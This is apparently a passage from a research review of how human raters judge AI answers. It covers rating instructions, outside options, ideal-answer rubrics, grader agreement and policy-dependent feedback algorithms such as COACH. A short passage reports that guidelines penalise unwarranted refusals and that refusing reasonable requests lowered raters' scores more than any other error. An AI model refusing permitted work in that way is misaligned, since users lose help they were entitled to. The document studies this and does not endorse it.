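In the most detailed recent protocol, raters are told to form a standard before they read the responses. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 16 people with at least a master's degree compared long research reports written by AI systems. They first noted what the question required, including its parts, scope and intended audience. They then read each report in full on its own before rereading the two side by side. A report lost credit for completeness if it left out evidence "that a knowledgeable reader would expect".

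The notes give raters what Kahneman and Miller call a category norm before either report can evoke a stimulus norm. It is more doubtful that raters can then read the second report without thinking of the first, since people in Brown and Reich's experiment were poor at excluding earlier weights from their judgments.

The instructions for *PADMÉ* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, instead tell raters to choose the conversation that better fits one named criterion and ignore everything else. They describe no ideal or imagined reader. Raters can also open the policy the agent had to follow, and those who do may use a written rule as their standard. The table summarises the wordings and the references they seem to imply.

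| Source | What raters judged | Implied reference | Other answers visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, quality | Which output they would rather get from a customer assistant | The other outputs, in a customer-service setting | Yes, for ranking |
| Ouyang and colleagues, relative toxicity | Whether the output was more toxic than expected | A forecast based on the input | Yes, for ranking |
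| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | How fully the answer met the request | Complete fulfilment of the request | Yes, one |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3 | The same, within the assistant's limits | The best such an assistant could do | Yes, one |
| Hosking and colleagues | How happy they would be as the user | Whatever they hoped for or expected | Yes, one |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Which answer they would prefer to receive | The other answer | Yes, one |
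| *From Feelings to Metrics* | Which answer served a described person better | The other answer, from that person's point of view | Yes, one |
| *Too Good to Be Real?* | Which answer they would like or endorse | The other answer, and perhaps typical posts | Yes, one |
| Lv and colleagues | Which report met the need better overall | The other report, and a knowledgeable reader's expectations | Yes, after a separate first reading |
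| *PADMÉ* | Which conversation fitted one criterion better | The other conversation | Yes, one |

Raters could see at least one other answer in every case, even when they scored each answer separately. They could therefore compare an answer with a real one on the screen instead of, or as well as, one they imagined. A user who presses a thumbs-up button usually has neither a second answer nor any instructions.

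### What the user would otherwise have had

None of the wordings in the table mentions what the user would have done without the chatbot, which economists call the outside option. The user might have searched the web, asked a friend or done nothing. Comparing with that alternative is a sensible way to judge whether the answer helped.

The tenant's answer has a quality of 6, and the simple rule scores it by adding 4 and subtracting the quality of the alternative. If the tenant would otherwise have read a charity's web page with a quality of 5, the score is 5. If the tenant would have found nothing, which counts as 0, the result is 10, which is capped at the maximum score of 7.

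The lowest rating on the HelpSteer2 helpfulness scale, "not useful", could naturally stand for having no answer, but the scale has no lower rating for an answer that leaves the user worse off. In one worked example, a user asks how to prevent and treat eczema, and a response blames a tainted body and soul and recommends better hygiene and spiritual guidance. It gets a 1 for helpfulness, one point above the minimum, although a person with eczema might be better off without it. A separate safety rating in the guidelines covers the danger, and the response fails it.

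HelpSteer3 annotators could also reject both responses as invalid. This choice is similar to an outside option, because it lets a rater indicate that neither answer is worth having. But Wang and colleagues removed every sample that even one annotator had rejected this way, so the remaining preference data shows which answer was better but not which pairs were rejected.

The outside option matters most in ratings of harm. To break ties between outputs that were untruthful or harmful in different ways, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors judge which was more likely to harm an end user. On one common understanding, an output harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it, so judging harm means comparing the output with the outside option.

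Having a better alternative to a chatbot can make its answer look either more or less harmful. Suppose a landlord has changed the locks, and a chatbot explains to the tenant how to pick them. The explanation adds a risk compared with no answer, but hardly any if the tenant could have found a video in a minute. Now suppose the chatbot gives the wrong deadline for claiming a deposit. The answer does real damage if the tenant would otherwise have read the correct date on a charity's page. It may do less if the tenant would have looked nothing up, since they might have missed the deadline anyway.

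Harm scales don't specify what raters should compare a response with. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the harm labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, which run upward from 0 for harmless to 3. A 0 could mean that the answer adds no harm beyond what the user could have found elsewhere, or that the text itself contains nothing harmful. Lock-picking instructions that are easy to find elsewhere might get a 0 in the first sense and a higher label in the second. Because the scale has nothing below 0, an answer that talks someone out of a dangerous plan can't score better than a harmless remark about the weather.

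In a pairwise comparison, a fixed outside option cancels out because both responses are compared with it. The exception is a pair that includes a refusal, because a refusal's value depends on what the user does next. In the earlier example of a polite refusal and full advice with a wrong deadline, suppose the advice is worth 4. A rater should prefer the refusal if they imagine the tenant getting help worth 7 from the charity it recommends, but should prefer the flawed advice if they imagine the tenant giving up.

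Some guidelines partly specify what raters should compare a response with. In HelpSteer2, raters had to rank an answer that declined for lack of internet access above one that made up facts. HelpSteer3 annotators could mark a refusal as unwarranted, but had to decide for themselves which ones were. In Hosking and colleagues' study, refusing a reasonable request lowered overall scores more than any other error. Their prompts asked for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, so a refusal usually left the user with nothing useful. We can infer little from this result about refusals of dangerous requests, where it is harder to guess what the user would have without an answer.

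### Leaving the standard open

Rating instructions are sometimes vague on purpose. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) observe in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* that many protocols don't fully specify the criteria for judging answers, especially when the raters are experts. The people collecting the data often feel that it isn't their place to tell specialists what matters, so they leave the reward model to learn it from the specialists' choices.

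The instructions for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* avoided presenting personalised answers as better, because the results might then have shown only that people can follow instructions. Lv and colleagues named four qualities for raters to consider but assigned the qualities no fixed weights. They wanted the data to show how people trade them off from one question to the next.

Raters may still get part of the standard from how they are trained and selected. Before starting, Lv and colleagues' raters judged 20 practice pairs and had to agree with the researchers' choices at least 80% of the time. More of these pairs appeared throughout the work, and raters whose accuracy fell too low had to retrain. Lv and colleagues say the practice round was meant to align how raters understood the four qualities, without enforcing one taste. Ouyang and colleagues also chose contractors partly by how well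 their rankings agreed with the researchers'. A rater can learn from such examples what counts as good enough, even if nobody states it.

An open standard also makes preferences hard to interpret. Hou and colleagues analysed 12,249 choices by researchers between AI answers to scientific questions. They estimated how features of the citations related to the chance that a researcher chose an answer, holding length and some other features constant. An answer whose sources were one standard deviation more varied than its rival's was 1.8 percentage points more likely to be chosen, and one with more citations overall was 3.5 points less likely. In a set of 169 choices by PhD-level annotators, the figures were 11.7 points more likely and 6.5 points less likely.

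These are correlations, and the choices alone don't explain them. The researchers may have found long strings of citations distracting, or compared the answers with how a colleague would reply. Hou and colleagues worry that even experts take lazy shortcuts when they judge citations, and recommend clear rubrics and tools that make the cited sources easier to check. A longer answer was 21.4 points more likely to win in the smaller dataset, but length had no reliable effect in the larger one.

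The open wording in Hosking and colleagues' study had a different drawback. Factual errors and details that contradicted the prompt lowered overall scores much less than refusals did. Raters who first checked the answers for a list of errors gave overall scores that reflected those errors more closely.

An open standard may also make people less consistent. When ten participants in the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study repeated their comparisons three days later, they preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 cases. They may have compared the answers with something different the second time, or the answers may have been close in quality. No group repeated the task with stricter instructions, so the figure can't show how much the wording contributed to the inconsistency.

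Evidence that clearer instructions help is just as hard to interpret. During HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues clarified how the guidelines applied to difficult cases, such as judging helpfulness when a prompt was unclear. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But they also kept only the three most similar ratings of each answer, and their contractor removed annotators who often disagreed with the rest. Both steps would have raised agreement even if the instructions had not changed.

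A protocol as narrow as *PADMÉ*'s avoids much of this ambiguity. But a rater who must ignore everything except one criterion can't show how much that criterion matters, which is what Lv and colleagues wanted to learn.

The arguments for open instructions mostly support letting raters choose their own criteria, and give little reason to let them choose what to compare a response with. For example, a developer can let housing lawyers decide how much accuracy matters relative to clarity and still tell them whether to compare a chatbot's advice with a colleague's or with what the tenant could have found online.

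### Instructions and what raters did

HelpSteer3 also suggests that judgments can drift from written guidelines. Under its guidelines, length should in most cases have had no direct effect on annotators' preferences unless the responses were otherwise tied. Yet 31.2% of their written justifications contained a word related to length or detail. Some annotators may have broken the rule, while others may have written "detailed" when they meant "complete", which the guidelines allowed them to reward.

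The annotators came from two companies and worked from largely the same guidelines. Scale AI's annotators rated responses to general, scientific and coding questions, and mostly called one response clearly better than the other. Translated's annotators rated responses to questions in other languages, and more often gave verdicts close to a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, explicitly or implicitly, to judge more firmly, but also that the multilingual questions may have been easier, so the responses differed less. It isn't possible to tell from the published guidelines which explanation is right.

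## Comparing with the ideal answer

If a rating scale gives its top mark to the "best" answer, or to one that fully meets the request, raters have reason to compare each answer with an ideal. That ideal could be the best possible answer, the best answer the assistant could give, or the best answer the rater can imagine. Which ideal the rater uses matters most when there is a better answer that the rater doesn't know about.

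### Three ideals for one question

Suppose a little-known law lets the tenant claim double the deposit if the landlord never registered it. The best possible answer, worth 9, would explain this law and apply it to the tenant's contract. The assistant can't see the contract, so the best it could write is worth 8. The actual answer, worth 6, clearly explains how to write to the landlord and then go to court, and a rater who has never heard of the law can't imagine a better one.

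The scoring rule in the earlier examples started from the midpoint of the scale. With a true ideal as the reference, that rule would leave the top half of the scale unused, because no answer can beat the ideal. A rater with an ideal in mind would more naturally start at 7 and subtract the answer's shortfall:

| Ideal | Its quality | Score of the actual answer (6) | Score of an answer that explains the law (8) |
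|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible answer | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Best this assistant could give | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Best the rater can imagine | 6 | 7 | 7 (capped) |

The rater in the last row gives both answers full marks, so these scores don't train a reward model to favor the one that could double the tenant's money. A rater who suspects that the chatbot invented the law might even give that answer a lower score. A rater who believes the answer may adopt it as the new ideal and then give the original answer a 5.

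Raters can only compare an answer with an ideal they have in mind. The best possible answer and the best answer the assistant could give affect a score only to the extent that the rater knows what they would contain.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that people should judge by the best behaviour that training on their choices could actually produce, rather than the best possible behaviour. They describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff edge or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but if people prefer it for that reason and the trained car copies it imperfectly, the car may go over the edge. Similarly, a rater might reward a chatbot for working out an exact legal deadline. If the chatbot will still get many deadlines wrong after training, it would be safer for it to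 tell the tenant where to check. Raters seldom know enough about the training to make that judgment.

### Regret and partial return

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, turned comparison with an ideal into a formula. They studied choices between segments, which are short stretches of behaviour such as a few moves of a vehicle. Most earlier work had assumed that people choose by partial return, R, the sum of the rewards within the segment:

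P(segment 1 preferred to segment 2) = σ(R₁ − R₂).

Knox and colleagues proposed that people choose by regret, meaning how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. When every move has a predictable result,

regret = V\*(start) − (R + V\*(end)),

where V\* is the total future reward that perfect play would earn from a given position. The chance of preferring segment 1 is then

P(segment 1 preferred to segment 2) = σ(regret₂ − regret₁).

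A segment's regret is the sum of its actions' advantages, with the sign reversed. Advantage is defined as before, except that it is measured against the best policy instead of the current one. A perfect segment has a regret of 0, and any other has a positive regret.

For example, suppose a vehicle on a grid loses one point per step until it reaches its goal, ten steps away. One segment moves it two steps towards the goal and another moves it two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The approaching segment has a regret of −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0. The retreating segment has a regret of −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4, the same figure as in the worked case in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023). The regret formula gives the approaching segment a 98% chance of being preferred.

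Partial return and regret can also rank two segments in opposite orders. Knox and colleagues compare a car speeding towards a brick wall with a car that has just escaped the wall with a scrape. Only the scraped car has lost points so far, so partial return ranks it lower, but regret ranks it higher.

To find out which formula fits people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. A van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep. It also lost a little money for each step and gained a little for coins. Participants drove the van, then each judged 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

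Fit was measured by a loss, where lower is better and random guessing gives 0.69. The regret formula had a loss of 0.57 and partial return 0.62. Very roughly, the regret formula gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 57%, compared with 54% for partial return. Regret fit better but still left much of the variation in people's choices unexplained. When there were few preferences to learn from, reward functions learned with the regret formula also led to near-perfect driving more often. With plenty of data, both formulas did well.

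The study is weaker evidence that people imagine an ideal. In a game where every move has a predictable result, regret is equivalent to how much a segment improves the van's prospects, counting the rewards along the way. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, treat this as a separate model and point out that the earlier study couldn't distinguish it from regret. A participant might have noticed that one van ended up nearer its destination without working out the best route. The researchers also told participants what everything in the game was worth, and people who rate legal advice don't have that information.

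For single chatbot answers, the two formulas mostly make the same predictions. The regret of answer y to prompt x is V\*(x) − r(x, y), where V\*(x) is the reward of the best possible answer. Like any fixed reference, V\*(x) cancels out when a rater compares two answers to the same prompt, so we can't tell from the choice whether the rater had an ideal in mind.

The formulas can differ again when raters see only part of a longer conversation. Suppose the assistant can either guess which country the tenant lives in and end the conversation with an answer worth 6, or ask, which is worth 0 but leads to an answer worth 9. If raters see only the next message, the partial return formula gives the guess a chance of over 99% of being preferred. The guess has a regret of 3 and the question has a regret of 0, so the regret formula gives the question a 95% chance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect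 the choice of formula to matter more as developers train language models on longer sequences of decisions.

### The case for an ideal reference

The main attraction of an ideal is that it could make pointwise ratings comparable across prompts. If every prompt has a best answer, and a score measures only how far a reply falls short of it, then a perfect reply gets a 7 whether the prompt is a greeting or a legal question, and a 5 always means the same shortfall. Developers could then pool scores from different prompts and raters, and compare this year's scores with last year's even if typical chatbots had improved.

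Comparing responses with the ideal answer works only if raters know what that answer is, agree on it, and keep it the same from one rating to the next. A point must also be worth the same for every prompt, so that falling two points short in a greeting matters as much as falling two points short in medical advice. Even then, scores would show how close each answer came to the best available, not how much good it did. For example, a perfect reply to "Hello" would outscore an incomplete answer that helped a tenant get a deposit back.

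### Noticing what is missing

Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, and that this is less true of people with less expertise. Written answers are also difficult to judge because a rater can find a false statement by reading the answer, but will notice a missing point only if they already know about it or at least suspect it.

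Consumer psychologists use the term "omission neglect" for the failure to notice missing information. In *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment* (Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues, 2003), 171 students read comments on four features of a bicycle and then listed the features that matter most in any bicycle. On average, they listed 2.25 of the four features they had read about, but only 1.23 of four others that a different group had read about. The 18 students who knew a lot about bicycles showed no reliable difference, though the group was too small to establish much.

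In another experiment, 83 students read about a car with a low price and three good features, then rated it from −4 to +4. Students who saw only this car rated it 1.29 on average and thought its features mattered more than the ones its description left out. Those who also saw a car with six other good features rated the first car 0.66 and did not think its features mattered more. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues recognise that the second car may also have lowered the rating by setting a higher standard. But the difference in ratings was no longer reliable once they accounted for how important students thought the features were, which suggests that much of it came from noticing the omissions.

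A list of criteria had a similar effect. In the last experiment, 98 business students read about three good features of a car, judged how much certain features mattered, and then rated the car. Those who judged a list of nine features rated it 0.31, while those who judged only the three they had read about rated it 1.65.

If people judge chatbot answers in the same way, a rater who sees only the tenant's answer will judge it by the advice it contains and overlook the missing law. Seeing another answer that mentions the law, or a checklist that includes it, should lower the score. But this is an inference from short product descriptions. Omissions might be even harder to notice in a long chatbot answer, because it looks more complete than three facts about a car.

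Raters who notice a gap may still misjudge it. According to *Consumer inference and the illusion of knowledge* (Kardes, Posavac and Gaffney, 2026), people often fill gaps with guesses, which then make them feel more certain. Warning people that something is missing can help, but *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* notes that someone has to make the effort to warn them.

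### Holding the ideal steady

Training raters in what a good answer contains may not help for long. Hernandez, Costa Filho and colleagues (2023), in *The benefits of deciding now and not later*, gave students a buying guide to air conditioners that described eight important features. The students could then choose between two models whose descriptions omitted all eight features, or put off the choice. Some faced this decision immediately and others a week later, while a control group never saw the guide.

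To measure whether students noticed the omissions, Hernandez and colleagues asked them to divide 100 points of importance between the features in the descriptions and "all other attributes". Students who chose immediately gave 20.2 points to the other attributes. Those who waited a week gave 14.2, about the same as the control group's 14.8. Yet the students who waited were the most confident in their decision, at 6.87 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.80 for the control group and 5.18 for those who chose immediately.

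Nearly half of the students in the delayed group did not return for the second part, though they were similar in age and other demographics to those who did. The students also read the guide only once, whereas paid raters use their guidelines repeatedly, which should help them remember. If raters do forget, however, their scores could rise over the weeks as they overlook more omissions, and the problem would not show in their confidence, which would also grow.

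### Putting the ideal on paper

An ideal answer can be written down as a rubric, a list of criteria for one particular prompt. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses rubrics to grade medical advice. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create 5,000 realistic medical conversations for it. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, so an answer can gain points for useful content and lose them for harmful content.

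Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) applied the method to law and finance in *PRBench*. They had 182 professionals write 1,100 tasks, each with 10 to 30 criteria. Each criterion had to concern only one thing and be clearly true or false of an answer. Together, the criteria had to cover "all aspects of a perfect response". A second expert reviewed and edited each task.

A rater using a rubric compares a response with the best answer the rubric's writers could imagine, rather than the best answer the rater can imagine. Suppose a lawyer writes a rubric for the tenant's question, with 8 points for the correct deadline, 5 for explaining how to write to the landlord and 7 for mentioning the law on double compensation. An answer that covers only the first two gets 13 of 20 points, or 65%. If the lawyer hadn't known about that law, the rubric would have had only 13 points and the same answer would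 have scored 100%.

Developers try to improve on the ideal answer one person would imagine by involving several people. In *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) had specialists in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting spend 10 to 20 hours on each task, including writing 15 to 60 criteria. Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. For *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, three different experts worked on each question in turn. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes separate teams of clinicians for writing the criteria, checking them against medical evidence and settling disputes. The criteria also had to match the strength of the evidence, for example by distinguishing findings that suggest a disease from findings that establish it.

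*ClinConsensus* (2026) gives each medical case 30 yes-or-no criteria. Some criteria apply to more than one case, and simpler cases have more of these shared criteria. Using 30 criteria for every case still doesn't make a criterion worth the same across cases.

Annotators for *RubricBench* (2026) wrote their criteria without seeing the answers, so that the answers couldn't influence the criteria. They had to work out requirements that the request only implied, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. However, an answer can't earn credit under such a rubric for a good idea that the annotator didn't think of.

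### How well graders agree

A written ideal is useful only if people agree on whether an answer meets it. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, each on whether one answer met one criterion. For comparison, *FrontierFinance* (2026) reports how consistently people graded AI systems' work on long financial tasks, and *Exposía* (2026) covers university instructors who graded students' research proposals on 36 criteria.

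| Source | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Whether medical answers met a criterion | Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Whether legal and financial answers met a criterion | 0.589 (Cohen's kappa) |
| Wang and colleagues | Whether scientific and business reports met a criterion | 0.912 (Fleiss' kappa) |
| *FrontierFinance* | Scores for financial work | 0.965 (correlation between graders and a lead expert) |
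| *Exposía* | Scores for student proposals | 0.198 (Krippendorff's alpha) |

Kappa and alpha are 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. A correlation can be high even if one grader is always stricter, so correlations can't be ranked directly against kappa and alpha values. Still, the figures vary enough to show that a rubric alone doesn't guarantee agreement.

Specific criteria probably help graders agree. One criterion in *ProfBench* is that a report states that breaching a particular liquidity policy could hurt an organisation's credit rating, which a grader can check almost word for word. In *Exposía*, agreement was lowest on the proposals' motivation, approach and methodology, where the instructors had to decide what counted as good. The instructors also gave nearly every proposal the same mark on some criteria, and alpha can then be very low even when graders rarely differ.

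Little of the physicians' disagreement came from some being stricter than others. Differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, so it seems unlikely that some consistently had a higher ideal in mind. They disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the user's message was ambiguous or left out important context, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty and 13.4% where the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself.

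Physicians may disagree because the ideal answer depends on facts about the patient, and they fill in missing facts differently. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend giving graders more of these facts, though their categories of uncertainty explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't show how much of the remaining variation comes from individual physicians judging inconsistently.

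Experts can also agree on a rubric that is incomplete. When Akyürek and colleagues asked independent experts to check finished rubrics, the experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid. But they could have done so without noticing that a criterion was missing, and the experiments on omission neglect suggest that people are poor at spotting omissions unprompted.

AI judges, which now do much of the grading, also grade better with a written description of the ideal answer. In *FrontierFinance*, the correlation between an AI judge's grades and experts' grades rose from 0.204 to 0.627 when the judge was given the rubric. Without the rubric, the judge used instructions written by someone with no financial expertise, so part of the gain may reflect poor instructions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric-based grading, reports that replacing AI-written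 criteria with expert-written ones improved judges' accuracy by about 27% on *RubricBench*.

A rubric's criteria may matter less than the answer they are based on. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), AI judges graded just as reliably with only an official answer (0.888, where 1 is perfect) as with the full rubric (0.880). Without either, they gave every answer nearly the same mark. The comparison used only a handful of questions, all with official answers, whereas many chatbot requests have no single correct answer.

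People can describe an ideal answer that is better than any they would write themselves. For *HealthBench Professional*, a successor to HealthBench based on clinicians' own uses of ChatGPT, three or more physicians wrote and revised each rubric over three phases. Doctors then answered the same requests with unlimited time and internet access, and scored 43.7. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4, running in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, scored 59.0. The AI's answers were therefore well above the standard of the doctors' own answers, but still well below the ideal described in the rubrics.

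## Comparing with what the assistant usually produces

People who use a chatbot every day know roughly what it will write before it answers, so they can compare each answer with its typical output. An answer that is better than usual seems good, even if it falls far short of the ideal, and one that is worse than usual seems poor.

Raters can base their idea of a typical answer on this chatbot's recent answers, on chatbots in general, or on what they believe this chatbot can do. Suppose the tenant's chatbot has lately given answers worth about 5, while chatbots in general give answers worth 4. The tenant has also read in an advertisement that this chatbot is as good as a housing lawyer, whose answers would be worth 7. Under the simple scoring rule, the answer worth 6 gets a 5 when compared with the chatbot's recent answers, a 6 when compared with chatbots in general, and a 3 when compared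 with its advertised ability. These standards differ most when a new model comes out, because users hear what it can do before they have seen any of its answers.

### The virtual dog

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) provides the most direct evidence that people judge a machine against its usual behaviour. In its experiment, people on Amazon Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to walk across a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. The researchers told each participant that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at this task, and showed examples of all three. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

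After every step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50. Labels along the slider ranged from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats, with "Do Nothing" at zero. Each participant watched three walks. On the first two, the dog behaved as described. On the third, it took the alright route in every group, because the researchers had programmed all its moves in advance. They then compared feedback on the first step of the third walk:

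| Behaviour on the first two walks | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People who were used to a bad dog mostly praised the step, and the others mostly punished it. The first group's feedback differed reliably from that of every other group (p < 0.01). Earlier studies had found only that people give less feedback as training goes on, which could be because they get tired. Fatigue can't easily explain why one group praises the same step that another punishes.

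The results only partly fit a comparison with the dog's usual behaviour. If participants had judged the step only against that behaviour, an alright dog that behaved as usual should have received feedback near zero, and a good dog that got worse should have received the harshest feedback. Instead, the alright dog's average was clearly negative and slightly lower than the good dog's, though the two groups did not differ reliably. Participants knew the shortest route, so they may have compared the dog with the ideal and punished it for not taking that route. They may also have been annoyed that the dog had ignored two rounds of feedback.

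### Why praise fades

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that an action's advantage over the current policy is a good model of such feedback. Suppose walking through the green squares is worth 2, the detour 5 and the shortest route 8 (the numbers are invented). While the dog always walks through the green squares, the detour has an advantage of 5 − 2 = +3. Once the dog takes the detour half the time, its average is 3.5 and the advantage falls to +1.5. The advantage is 0 when the dog always takes the detour and −3 once it has learned the shortest route.

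As the dog improves, the trainer thus praises, then ignores and finally punishes the same behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that this is a sensible way to teach, because the trainer doesn't need to keep praising what the dog already does and can reward an imperfect step if it is an improvement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this with an ordinary reward function, which gives the same reward for correct behaviour every time.

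To learn from such feedback, MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). In a standard actor-critic algorithm, one component chooses actions and another estimates how much better each action turned out than expected. In COACH, a person takes over the second job. After action a in situation s, with feedback f, the basic update is

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a),

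where θ stands for the numbers that determine the policy, π(s, a) is the probability of the action, and α sets the size of the step. The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that makes the action more likely. Positive feedback moves the policy in that direction, negative feedback moves it the opposite way, and zero leaves it unchanged.

Subtracting the policy's average does no harm here, because any amount that is the same for every action in a situation cancels out of the update on average. A person who reports an action's full value therefore moves the policy in the same direction as one who reports only its advantage, provided the algorithm uses the feedback while the policy is still the one the person was judging.

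### When an algorithm treats relative feedback as fixed

TAMER, an older algorithm, treats feedback as a fixed property of an action. It fits a function to all the feedback it has received and then chooses the action with the highest predicted feedback. According to *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), this assumes that people judge each action against a fixed, ideal policy, regardless of how well the machine currently behaves.

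MacGlashan and colleagues used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, to show what can go wrong. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. A trainer first gave it many rapid rewards for staying still, which added up to a large total, and then taught it to drive forward at the cylinder. When both objects appeared, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single small reward for this, it drove forward.

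Suppose TAMER has learned to predict feedback of 10 for staying and 5 for driving forward. A new reward of 1 for staying then lowers its estimate for staying. If that estimate drops to 4, driving forward has the higher estimate, so mild praise for the right action has taught the robot to stop doing it. Under COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

The robot learned all five tested behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, but only three with TAMER. This was a demonstration rather than a fair comparison of the algorithms. The only trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately gave less praise as the robot improved, and the team designed the unlearning scenario to expose the problem.

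Other comparisons have given more mixed results. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a 2019 survey, notes that in MacGlashan and colleagues' simulations, success depended critically on whether the feedback was the kind the algorithm assumed. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) considered three kinds of feedback: a fixed reward for each action, a simple mark for whether the action matched the trainer's intended policy, and the advantage. They found that the original COACH could settle on poor behaviour under the first two. Their modified version converges under all three, so its designer doesn't have to know which comparison people make. TAMER had difficulty with advantage feedback in their simulation, but they acknowledge it has done well in others.

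Reusing old feedback creates a further problem. Arumugam and colleagues extended COACH to Minecraft, where people taught an agent simple tasks in 10 to 15 minutes. Their version saves and reuses feedback to get more out of each piece. It corrects for how much the action's likelihood has changed since the person judged it, but not for any change in the person's standard. Praise for an early, clumsy improvement therefore still counts as praise after the agent has improved further.

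Like TAMER, a chatbot's reward model fits a fixed score, in this case to each prompt and answer, if it learns from pointwise ratings. Developers may also combine ratings that people gave months apart to chatbots of very different quality.

### Beliefs about what a machine can do

A rater may also think about what the machine would do next. Dandekar and colleagues, whose car on a cliff road appeared earlier, built this into a formula. The belief-based model of Dandekar and colleagues replaces the regret model's ideal with a policy that people imagine the machine will follow after training. Leaving aside discounting and a scaling constant,

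P(segment 1 preferred to segment 2) = σ(A₁ − A₂),

where A₁ and A₂ are the total advantages of the two segments over the imagined policy. Dandekar and colleagues suggest that people might imagine the machine's current policy, a typical policy for similar machines, or the best that such machines can manage. These correspond closely to a chatbot's recent answers, chatbots in general and a chatbot's believed ability.

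In one of their examples, a machine can take a safe action worth 0 or a risky one. After the risky action, it must make a further choice that either wins or loses 10 points. If it chooses correctly with probability q, the risky action is worth 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10. A rater who believes q is 0.9 values the risky action at +8 and recommends it. If q is really 0.3, the risky action is worth −4, and the machine would have done better to take the safe one.

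Dandekar and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage. Suppose a rater misjudges the long-run value of one action in one situation by δ, compared with the belief that would lead to the best training result. The trained machine's expected total reward then falls by at most

δ / (1 − γ),

where γ is between 0 and 1 and measures how much the next step's reward counts relative to the present one. With δ = 2 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 20 points. With γ = 0, when nothing after the present action matters, it is at most 2. The proof assumes that people's choices contain no random errors and that the machine learns a policy that respects every one of them. Real training meets neither condition.

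To see what happens in a less tidy case, they simulated a machine crossing a small grid with a goal worth 200 points and cliffs that cost 200. With some probability, the machine moved at random instead of as intended. Simulated raters judged 100 random routes while assuming a probability that could be wrong. The table gives the machine's average total reward after training:

| Randomness the raters assumed | Actually 0 | Actually 0.1 | Actually 0.3 | Actually 0.5 |
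|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

A correct belief about the machine gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was the machine with a randomness of 0.1, which did better when raters assumed it was perfect. Underestimating the machine also lowered the reward more than overestimating it. When raters assumed a perfect machine was very erratic, the reward fell from 7.92 to 3.47. When they assumed a very erratic machine was perfect, it fell only from −7.36 to −8.45.

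### Priming people about a self-driving car

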